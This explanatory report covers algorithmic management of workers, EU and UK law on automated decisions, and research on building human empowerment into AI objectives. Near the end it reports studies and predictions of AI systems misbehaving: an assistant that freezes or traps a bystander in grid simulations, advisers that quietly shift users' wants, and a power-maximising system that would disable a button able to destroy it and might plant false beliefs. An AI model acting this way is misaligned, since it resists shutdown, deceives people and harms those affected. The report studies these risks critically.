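The best evidence on influence comes from *Computer in Command* (Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard, 2024), which surveyed union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, mostly in warehouses and customer service. The survey received 5,141 complete responses and 1,628 partial ones. It asked about eight practices, such as software that allocates tasks, tracks breaks or compares colleagues on a leaderboard. The researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 (no algorithmic management) to 1 (the most), and also scored job autonomy and stress from 0 to 1.

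Among otherwise similar employees, predicted autonomy fell from 0.82 with no algorithmic management to 0.61 with the most, and stress rose from 0.35 to 0.58. The fall in autonomy is about 0.9 standard deviations, three times the gap for fully platformised employees in the AIM-WORK survey. The difference is larger partly because it compares the two ends of the index, in industries the researchers chose for their widespread use of such software.

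Two further questions measured employees' influence: how much say they have in company decisions that affect their work, and how far the company consults them before introducing new computer systems. The estimated change in autonomy between no algorithmic management and the most depends on this influence score, which also runs from 0 to 1:

change in autonomy = −0.249 + 0.311 × influence

Employees with no influence lose 0.25 points of autonomy, while those at the median influence score of 0.25 lose 0.17. The loss disappears at a score of 0.8, which few respondents reached.

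The same regressions show how influence and software combine. These are the predicted differences from an employee who has no influence and no algorithmic management:

| Situation | Autonomy | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Most algorithmic management, no influence | −0.25 | +0.22 |
| No algorithmic management, full influence | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| Most algorithmic management, full influence | +0.29 | −0.09 |

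On these estimates, influence has about as large an effect as algorithmic management. An employee with full influence and heavy algorithmic management is better off on both measures than one with neither.

Jensen and colleagues conclude that influence can prevent the loss of autonomy, but that algorithmic management appears to increase stress whether or not employees have influence. The second conclusion is less secure because the estimates are so uncertain. The estimated rise in stress is 0.22 with no influence and 0.12 with full influence, but influence might remove all of the increase or none of it. Employees' accounts suggest that it helps. Among those with little influence, 55% said the software made them more stressed, compared with 23% of those with a lot.

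*Computer in command* (2024), a summary of the study by its publisher, the think tank FEPS, quotes one of the researchers as saying there are limits to how much surveillance employees can take without harm. Influence may therefore work partly by keeping surveillance within those limits.

These figures don't prove that giving employees a say would restore their autonomy. Participants answered the survey only once, and only 15.3% of the invited union members took part. A manager who trusts the staff may both consult them and use monitoring software gently, so their staff may report the same monitoring as other employees but experience a milder form of it. The measures also overlap, since someone who can influence decisions about how they work will probably also say that they can decide how to work. Contented employees may also give favourable answers to every question.

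Union members may have more ways than other workers to turn a complaint into a change, and Nordic unions are unusually strong. Several of the organisations behind the study belong to the labour movement and have an interest in finding that employee influence helps, though they also report the less convenient result on stress.

### Helping to design the algorithm

People can also have a say in the rules an algorithm follows. In Pittsburgh, the charity 412 Food Rescue collects surplus food and has to decide which local organisation gets each donation. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues developed WeBuildAI, a system that let donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and the charity's staff help design an algorithm for these decisions.

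Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and the time since they last received a donation. Software used the answers to build a model of that person's priorities. For every new donation, each model ranks the possible recipients and gives them points by rank. If there are three, the first gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none. The software adds up the points from all the models and recommends the highest-scoring recipients to a staff member.

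Participants came to see the process as fairer and understood more about how the algorithm worked. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been making the decisions.

Nobody's wages depended on this algorithm, and a company that wants faster deliveries has less reason than a charity to share control. Even where participation works, each person has little control, because one model among twenty will seldom change which organisation comes first. The *contingency* between one driver's preferences and the outcome is therefore close to zero. Participants gain a voice and a share in the group's control. Collective bargaining works in a similar way, and it can also limit what the software does, as German works councils have done with monitoring.

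Participation can also fail if it comes too late. A company that has already bought a scheduling system may consult its staff only about the colour of the app. The Nordic questions would not distinguish this from a consultation in which employees could have stopped the purchase, except through employees' own sense of how much the consultation mattered.

### Permission to adjust the result

A less ambitious remedy leaves the algorithm as it is and lets people alter its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this with forecasts in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). In their first experiment, 288 people predicted 20 real students' percentile ranks on a maths test and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A statistical model could make the forecasts for them, but they knew it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

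When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted change:

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

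Cutting the limit on adjustments to the forecast from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference. Yet a change of 2 can at best reduce an error of 17.5 to 15.5, and both errors earned the same bonus under the experiment's payment rule. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that people wanted some control over the outcome but were not especially concerned about how much.

In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than people who couldn't, and those with a limit of 10 were as satisfied as those with no limit. In the second round of forecasts, people who chose limited adjustment were also more accurate. They were wrong by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model.

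People have consistently been more willing to use forecasts they can adjust. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model that was wrong by about 80 bicycles on average. Letting people change the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose it from 51% to 74%. The effect also applies to human forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people adjust another person's forecasts raised use of those forecasts from 21% to 41%, about the same increase as for an algorithm's.

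These experiments measured choice and satisfaction, so they don't show directly that people felt more in control. If people did, the two-percentile limit gave them that feeling but almost no actual control. Suppose a button in a courier's app lets her extend each delivery deadline by two minutes, but the app penalises her only for being more than twenty minutes late. She may like the app better, but her penalties will hardly change. If the button also let her stop for a toilet break without a penalty, it would increase her agency too. A company could tell the two cases apart by giving the button to a random half of its couriers and comparing their penalties and breaks with those of the other half.

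*The Illusion of Control*, a study of social media feeds, found that people were more satisfied with their feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect when they returned to the question in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. Dummy controls may satisfy people less than the first result suggested, particularly if people have time to notice that nothing happens.

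The forecasting experiments also studied people who use an algorithm, whereas a suspended driver is subject to one. Newman and colleagues found that letting staff slightly adjust an algorithm's decisions does little to make them seem fairer to the people they affect. The difference may lie in who can make the adjustment, since a manager's power to change a bonus gives the employee more control only if the employee can influence the manager.

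### Explanations

An explanation can restore control only if it shows people something they can change. In the rental experiment, explanations had less effect than letting people make adjustments. Bohlen and colleagues showed half of the participants graphs of exactly how the temperature, the time of day and other factors affected the model's forecast, but detected no significant increase in the share who chose to use the model.

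In the Nordic survey, explanations appear more useful. Among employees who strongly disagreed that management explains its decisions clearly, the highest level of algorithmic management was associated with 0.28 points less autonomy than none at all. The difference was only 0.07 points among those who strongly agreed. The associated increase in stress was similar in the two groups, at 0.22 and 0.18 points respectively. This pattern fits the finding by Cram and colleagues that transparency did not protect Uber drivers from the harm of feeling threatened.

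The Nordic question covered management decisions in general, though, and did not mention software. Managers who explain their decisions probably differ from other managers in many ways, and employees may be responding to those differences more than to the explanations.

### Appeals

An appeal lets people challenge a decision after it has been made. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises research in which a legitimate way to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer and affected whether people accepted the result. In one experiment, people thought an algorithm's division of tasks or goods within a group was fairer when they could correct it or appeal. People also see an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it than when someone new does.

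Human oversight does not seem to have the same effect on its own. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment in which the chance to contest a decision improved perceived fairness, but there was no evidence that human oversight did. This makes sense if people care about having influence. Being able to contest a refusal gives a loan applicant a chance to change the outcome, whereas learning that an employee checks the software's work does not.

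The benefit of being able to act, for example by appealing, depends on whether the action can change the outcome. Robodebt recipients could appeal, and some won, but the scheme kept averaging other people's income. If appeals almost never succeed, offering them might make a procedure seem fairer to people who read about it in an experiment, but less fair to people who have appealed.

### Do human reviewers overturn automated decisions?

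In some agencies they often do. Since 2016, child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score to help them decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) compares their decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the software had decided alone:

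| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Workers using the software | 50% | 43% | 7 points |

The workers must have departed from the software in at least 18 of every 100 cases involving Black children and 7 of every 100 involving white children. They narrowed the racial gap, but we can't tell from these figures whether they investigated the right families. There is some evidence that such workers can recognise the software's mistakes. Staff on a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow the software when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

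In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. They found that caseworkers ignored mid-range scores but took notice of very high and very low ones. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and on particular risk factors. A family with a mid-range score therefore gets something close to an ordinary human decision, while the score counts for more against a family at the top of the range.

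Overruling software is also different from correcting it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. A defendant before such a judge might get a different result, but if the judge's overrides are unrelated to the facts of the case, the defendant gains no control by arguing those facts.

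Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because they let government agencies and software vendors escape responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works, before a democratic body approves the system. A single review would then cover everyone the system affects, and no claimant would have to appeal. But it relies on officials being honest. The Australian officials who took averaging out of their Cabinet proposal could have misled this kind of review too.

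In the studies of child welfare and bail, staff see a recommendation before they make a decision. The studies don't show what happens when a driver or claimant complains afterwards, when the reviewer has a finished decision to defend and perhaps very little time. An employee who has to review 200 suspensions in an eight-hour day has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. That is enough time to confirm that a driver's average rating is below 4.60, but not to find out that a road closure caused the bad ratings.

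### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general protection against automated decisions, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

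The word "alone" creates a loophole, since an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed it in 2023, when it ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains.

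In the same year, a Dutch appeal court considered the case of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after the company's software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not convinced that the staff's involvement had been much more than symbolic, and applied Article 22.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to the sensitivity explanations that Binns and colleagues tested. If the company claims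 that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

These rulings strengthen people's position considerably, but each began with someone willing to go to court over a refusal. The Austrian customer's case took years, and few people would fight that long over a phone contract.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted more specific rules for platform workers in 2024. The rules cover information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest decisions that affect working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). They also bar platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

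Under the directive, a person, not the software, would have to make any decision to suspend the account of the driver whose average falls to 4.59. The driver would get written reasons by the day the suspension starts and could discuss them with someone at the company. If the driver asked for a review, the platform would have to reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the software would need the authority to override it, and the platform could not punish them for doing so.

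The driver might still be unable to work during those two weeks. Someone who earns €600 a week would lose €1,200 even if the appeal succeeded, unless the platform paid compensation. The directive also can't guarantee that the person who decides on the suspension does more than look at the number.

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian news report that draws on EUobserver. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status.

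In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report that only three countries, not including Lithuania, had implemented the law by the day before the deadline, and that about half of the others were debating legislation. Some of that legislation may disappoint workers. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, Stawiska (2026) reports that unions have warned that other governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

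Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the states, was still asking the government for a draft bill that autumn. It also suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracted couriers. Subcontracting makes it harder for couriers to know whom to challenge, because one company may pay them while another directs their work through its app.

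About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. In most of the countries that missed the deadline for implementing the directive, a courier can't simply take the platform to court under it, because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. The GDPR still applies to platforms.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that recruit or evaluate workers, allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, assess eligibility for public benefits, or score people's creditworthiness. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and must account for people's tendency to trust machines too readily. Employers that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell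 employees and their representatives before they start using it.

Anyone significantly affected by a decision that relies on such a system can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is potentially wider than Article 22 because it also covers decisions a person makes with the software's help.

The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and benefits were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so people will probably get little use out of it before the end of 2027.

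The Act is also limited to artificial intelligence. It does not cover software that only follows rules people wrote, so it probably would not cover the driver's suspension or Robodebt's division of annual income by 26. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive are better suited to such cases because they apply to automated decisions however simple or complex the software is.

### How Britain loosened its rules

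Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. The Act lets organisations use software to make most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. Organisations must still give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under the Act, a decision counts as automated unless a person is meaningfully involved in making it.

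If a British and a French lender each use software to reject a loan application, the French applicant can argue that the software should not have decided at all, and the lender then has to show that an exception applies. The British applicant can usually challenge only the result. The two applicants have about the same control over the outcome if both lenders conduct careful reviews, but if the reviews are perfunctory, the British applicant is worse off for having lost the stronger argument, that the software should not have decided.

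The practical difference may be small, because the EU's exceptions are broad and a lender can often ask for consent. There is no good evidence yet on whether the change has made people in Britain feel less in control. It does make them rely more on the right to contest decisions, which helps only those who use it.

### Rights that people don't use

People can't exercise a right over a system they don't know about. The GDPR requires employers to tell staff what personal data they collect. Yet when Jensen and colleagues asked employees in the Nordic survey whether their computer activity was monitored, 73% were unsure or didn't know. These were union members in countries with strong protections. In Finland, according to FEPS, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt able to influence decisions about algorithms.

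Losses at each stage of an appeal multiply. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 1,000 drivers. Half of them know that they can appeal, 40% of those do so, and half of the appeals succeed:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 100 accounts restored

The platform would restore 200 accounts if it hired reviewers who upheld every justified appeal, and 500 if it kept its present reviewers but got every driver to appeal.

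A platform could reduce the administrative burden of appealing by making the appeal link prominent, filling in the form with data it already holds, and keeping the account open until someone replies. It could also review every suspension without waiting for a request, which is roughly the aim of the Platform Work Directive's requirement of a human decision. That would protect drivers who are too ill, busy or discouraged to appeal. But it would do less for their sense of control than winning an appeal themselves, because the account would stay open whether or not they did anything.

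## How could human agency be written into an AI system's objective?

Developers could score an AI system on how much the people around it can do, and train it to raise that score. The best-known score, *empowerment*, measures in bits how far a person's actions can determine what happens next, but it counts trivial options as much as important ones. A 2026 proposal instead counts the goals people could reach, giving the most weight to people who can reach the fewest. Researchers have tested these ideas mainly in small simulated grids. In a study of a coding assistant, researchers measured how much programmers liked and used it, not whether they felt in control.

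### From a principle to a number

A trained system's *objective* is the number that developers adjust the system to improve. Suppose a delivery company trains its dispatch software to minimise average delivery time. If denying couriers their breaks saves four seconds per delivery, training will favour doing so, because couriers' control over their day isn't part of the objective. A handbook policy of keeping couriers in control won't change that. Someone has to define that control as a quantity that a computer can calculate for each possible action. The company could then maximise that quantity, combine it with delivery time, or forbid any action that lowers it.

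A survey score such as mastery would be a risky objective, because a system could raise it without giving couriers any more say. Most proposals therefore try to measure agency itself.

### Empowerment in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S′) over all p(a)

Here A is the person's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state of the world some time later, and p(a) gives the probability of each action. The *mutual information*, I(A; S′), is the amount that knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state:

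I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ given A)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Engineers use the same formula for the *capacity* of a communication channel, the most information it can carry. Empowerment treats the person's actions as the message sent and the later state of the world as the signal received.

Suppose a courier can request any of eight shifts and always gets the one she requests. If she requests each equally often, the uncertainty about her shift is log2 8 = 3 bits. Knowing her request removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 3 bits. With two shifts to choose from, her empowerment is log2 2 = 1 bit. If the software ignores requests, her empowerment is 0 bits, however varied her shifts are, because her request gives no information about which shift she gets.

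Empowerment is lower when the outcome also depends on chance. If an appeal raises a suspended driver's chance of getting the account back from 5% to 60%, the choice of whether to appeal gives the driver about 0.28 bits of empowerment. With two actions and two outcomes, empowerment is zero exactly when the choice of action makes no difference to the outcome's probability, which means the contingency ΔP is zero. Empowerment extends the same idea to any number of actions and outcomes.

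Because the measure takes the maximum, it depends on what people could do, not on what they usually do. A courier who requests the same shift every week still has 3 bits. But the measure also fully counts options that people don't know about. If the platform hides its appeal form, the driver's empowerment remains 0.28 bits.

### Why worthless options count

The formula has no term for what anyone wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this omission can make a useless system score higher than a helpful one. In the paper's example, a person has three steps to act and might have any of four goals. An assistant can give the person one of two interfaces.

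Suppose an assistant can give a person one of two interfaces to use for three steps, and the person has four possible goals. One interface is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices per step and 3 × log2 8 = 9 bits in total. The other interface lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or log2 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment will therefore provide the switches, although they leave the person unable to reach any of the goals.

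A courier app could do much the same by offering hundreds of colour schemes while fixing everyone's hours. Adding switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large, so the problem does not depend on these particular numbers.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was something a person might want, and compared 50 situations in each. Situations with higher empowerment tended to be those in which people could reach their goals more reliably, but ranking the situations by these two measures gave considerably different orders. Empowerment is therefore at best a rough guide to how reliably people can reach their goals, even when none of the options are worthless.

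### Following intentions while depleting agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an assistant that does what its users ask can still erode their agency. Safety research often treats a person's intention as a fixed target, but a system that advises someone every day also influences what that person intends.

A system scored on approval can improve its score by solving people's problems better or by shifting people towards wants that are easier to satisfy. Mitelut and colleagues expect systems to end up shifting people's wants, because complex human aims are hard to predict and serve. For example, a careers assistant might learn that users quickly approve of safe, familiar jobs. After some years of its advice, they may no longer consider starting a business, although the assistant has never lied or disobeyed an instruction. They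 may not notice the change, since a goal that someone has adopted feels like their own.

Mitelut and colleagues therefore want agency to be a separate part of the objective. They rate each of a person's goals by its contribution to well-being and by how able the person is to achieve it. They then predict the rating after each possible action, and choose the action with the highest value of:

predicted approval + sum of (weight × rating after the action)

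The sum covers every goal of every affected person. The weight is 1 if a goal's rating stays the same or rises, and some other value if it falls. The weighting is meant to stop a large gain on one goal from justifying the complete loss of another.

Taken literally, the formula fails to do that. Suppose someone has three goals rated 10 each, and the weight for a falling goal is 0.25:

| Ratings after the action | Plain sum | Weighted sum |
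|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 25, 10, 4 | 39 | 36 |
| 25, 10, 0 | 35 | 35 |

The 0.25 weight takes three points off the action that damages a goal but nothing off the action that destroys one, because 0.25 × 0 is still 0. Destroying a goal therefore still scores higher (35) than leaving all three alone (30). Subtracting a multiple of each goal's fall would work better. If the system subtracted twice the fall, the destructive action would score 35 − 20 = 15 and the damaging one 39 − 12 = 27, both below 30.

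Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses between four actions. One action gives 1 point every time, and the others give 4 points a quarter of the time, 10 points a tenth of the time, or 100 points one time in a hundred, so each averages 1 point per choice. In the first simulation, the person chose at random while an AI estimated each action's value from the rewards it observed. Over 10,000 choices, chance runs of rewards led the AI to rank the 10-point action highest 31% of the time and the 100-point action only 18% of the time.

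The researchers then let the person's values for the actions drift at random. Without an AI, the person kept choosing all four about equally often. When they added an AI that recommended the action it rated highest, and let each recommendation slightly raise that action's value to the person, one action crowded out the rest, even though the nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random drift. Preventing the AI from updating its initial estimate of the person's values weakened the effect but didn't remove it. A hard limit on how far the AI could lower an option's value preserved the choices.

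Such a small nudge can matter because random changes mostly cancel out. Ten thousand random steps of size 1 typically leave a value about 100 away from its start, while 10,000 nudges of 0.005 in the same direction add up to 50. But the researchers assumed that recommendations make an option more attractive, and included nothing to counteract this, such as boredom or a friend's advice. The simulation shows that agency loss is possible under these assumptions, whereas Mitelut and colleagues call it the necessary result of this kind of optimisation.

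All four actions also remained available throughout, but the person's preferences narrowed. Whether that is a loss of agency depends on whether the person would endorse the change after thinking about it, and a simulated chooser can't think about it. The simulations tested a simple limit on influence, not the penalty in the formula.

### Training a real assistant

Empowerment is hard to calculate exactly in all but very small environments, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses predictability to train a coding assistant. When programmers write routine code, the next line is easy to predict, so their typing has little influence on how the program turns out. An assistant can type that part for them and stop where they have a real choice to make.

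The researchers picked random starting points in programs that people had written. From each point, they found the longest stretch of the person's code to which a language model gave a combined probability above a threshold, and trained the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model gives the next four words probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three have a combined probability of 0.77, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.23, so the assistant is trained to suggest three words and then let the person continue.

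In a study of 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test, an AI playing the programmer succeeded on difficult problems almost three times as often, on average, with this assistant as with one trained on the same kind of data without the stopping rule.

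This is encouraging evidence that an objective based on empowerment can produce a useful assistant. But predictability is a poor guide to importance. A language model may have trouble predicting what a programmer will name a variable, which hardly matters, yet easily predict that the program will store customers' addresses, which the programmer might want to reconsider. Ellis and colleagues' results also concern preference and use, and a programmer could prefer the assistant because it interrupts less, without feeling any more in control of the program.

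### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases its user's empowerment can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it hard for other staff to arrange their own work.

They studied the problem in simulated 5 by 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. Each grid contains a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a *bystander* whom the assistant has not been told to help. The user and the bystander head for target squares, and a new target appears whenever one of them arrives. The assistant can move boxes that get in their way.

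To estimate empowerment, the researchers measured how much a character's next move affected its position three steps later, assuming that everyone moved at random in between. This gives the mutual information for one fixed pattern of behaviour, whereas the original definition uses the maximum. They classed a result as disempowerment if the bystander's total empowerment over a run was lower with the trained assistant than with an assistant that acted at random.

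They trained assistants with two objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other was to work out the user's current goal and help with it. For each level of assistant ability, they generated 100 layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses out: empowerment objective | Bystander loses out: goal objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
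| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made a clear difference only when the assistant was powerful. An assistant that pursued the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when the bystander was near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bystander's movements interfered with the goal. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, which may have removed the reason to freeze them.

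In other layouts the harm was less direct. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the target for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user.

The 96% figure is striking, but several of the others are less informative. The rates count any loss, however small, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm bystanders would score about 50%. With 100 layouts, results between 40% and 60% are compatible with that. The layouts are also artificial and start the user where boxes can trap them, so the rates don't show how often a real scheduling assistant would harm colleagues.

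One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tested this in another set of 110 layouts. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's success in reaching targets. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight, but say there is no obvious right answer about whom to favour. A plain sum also has the weakness that a large gain for one person can offset another person losing everything.

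### A fair objective for many people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to address both worthless options and unequal gains. They start from a list of goals a person might have, and the AI never tries to find out which one the person actually holds. For each goal, the AI estimates the person's chance of achieving it if they pursued it, discounted for delay. Heitzig and Potham call this the person's *capability* for that goal.

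The estimate uses a model of how people actually behave, so hidden options count for less. Suppose only one suspended driver in ten finds the appeal form, and an appeal raises the chance of getting the account back from 5% to 60%. Ignoring delay, a driver who wants the account back has a capability of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105. If the platform made the form impossible to miss, capability would rise to as much as 0.6, but empowerment would not change.

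The formula for one person's power adds up the squares of these capabilities:

power = log2 (sum of capability²)

Someone who can achieve any of eight goals for certain has log2 8 = 3 bits, the same as before. Squaring the probabilities lowers the score when outcomes are uncertain. A person choosing between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while a person choosing between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log2 (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Empowerment would give both people 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from conditions such as that adding an unreachable goal should change nothing. The conditions require an exponent above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 as a natural choice.

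The next formula combines people:

combined power = −log2 (sum of 2^(−ξ × power))

The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. With ξ = 1, it treats three ways of dividing 4 bits between two couriers as follows:

| Power of each courier | Combined power |
|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 1.00 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 0.68 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | −0.09 |

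If two couriers have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, no gain to one can compensate for the other losing their last bit, but large enough gains to two other people could. Heitzig and Potham's condition implies that protecting one person's last choice against gains by *k* others, who also start with 1 bit each, requires a ξ of at least log2 (*k* + 1), or about 20 for a million others. A system for a whole country would therefore need a much higher ξ than one for a household. Otherwise, it could sacrifice a few people's last choices to benefit many others.

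Heitzig and Potham use similar formulas to combine power over time and across uncertain futures. The formulas give more weight to periods of low power and to the near future, and they lead the AI to favour actions that reduce the risk of a very bad outcome. The AI chooses high-scoring actions more often than low-scoring ones, but not always the highest, because the formula will probably miss something about power, and a system that maximised it completely might exploit that omission.

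### How such a system would behave

Heitzig and Potham predict from simple models that the system would ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and is fairly patient, asking once raises their capability from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly, because the delay and the risk of a mistaken "no" outweigh the benefit. The system would also commit in advance to how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they know what a command will do. It would usually divide resources equally.

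An AI system with the objective of increasing human power would limit the number of options it offered, because people make more mistakes with long menus. The best number is about (e^β − 1) ÷ (exponent − 1), where β is how reliably the person chooses and a higher exponent gives more weight to reliability. With β = 2 and an exponent of 2, that is about six. In the same model, a person choosing from six options picks one they didn't want about 40% of the time, compared with 12% for a menu of two. Six options still give more total power than two, though many people would probably prefer the shorter menu.

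Other predictions are more worrying. The system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would permanently remove its help. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without. The system leaves the pause button working only if the person has less than about a 1 in 11 chance of pressing it at each opportunity. The system might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call these effects undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it.

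The 2026 paper contains no experiments. The only test, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), used an earlier version in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot knew only that the person might want to reach any open square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test is a good demonstration that a robot can help someone without knowing their goal. But it included only one person, so it couldn't test the formula for sharing power fairly, and it didn't include a pause button.

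### The cost of computation

Evaluating even short plans takes a lot of computation. A person with five possible actions per step has 125 possible sequences over three steps and about 95 trillion over twenty, not counting anyone else's actions. Yang and colleagues looked only three steps ahead, and could train an assistant for one layout in about three minutes on a single graphics card. A platform with thousands of couriers would have to estimate how each dispatch decision affects everyone's options over the following weeks.

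Mitelut and colleagues concede that calculating the effects on everyone is probably intractable. They suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. This check would rule out some terrible actions, but most shift changes and rating thresholds would pass. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop approximations that work at scale.

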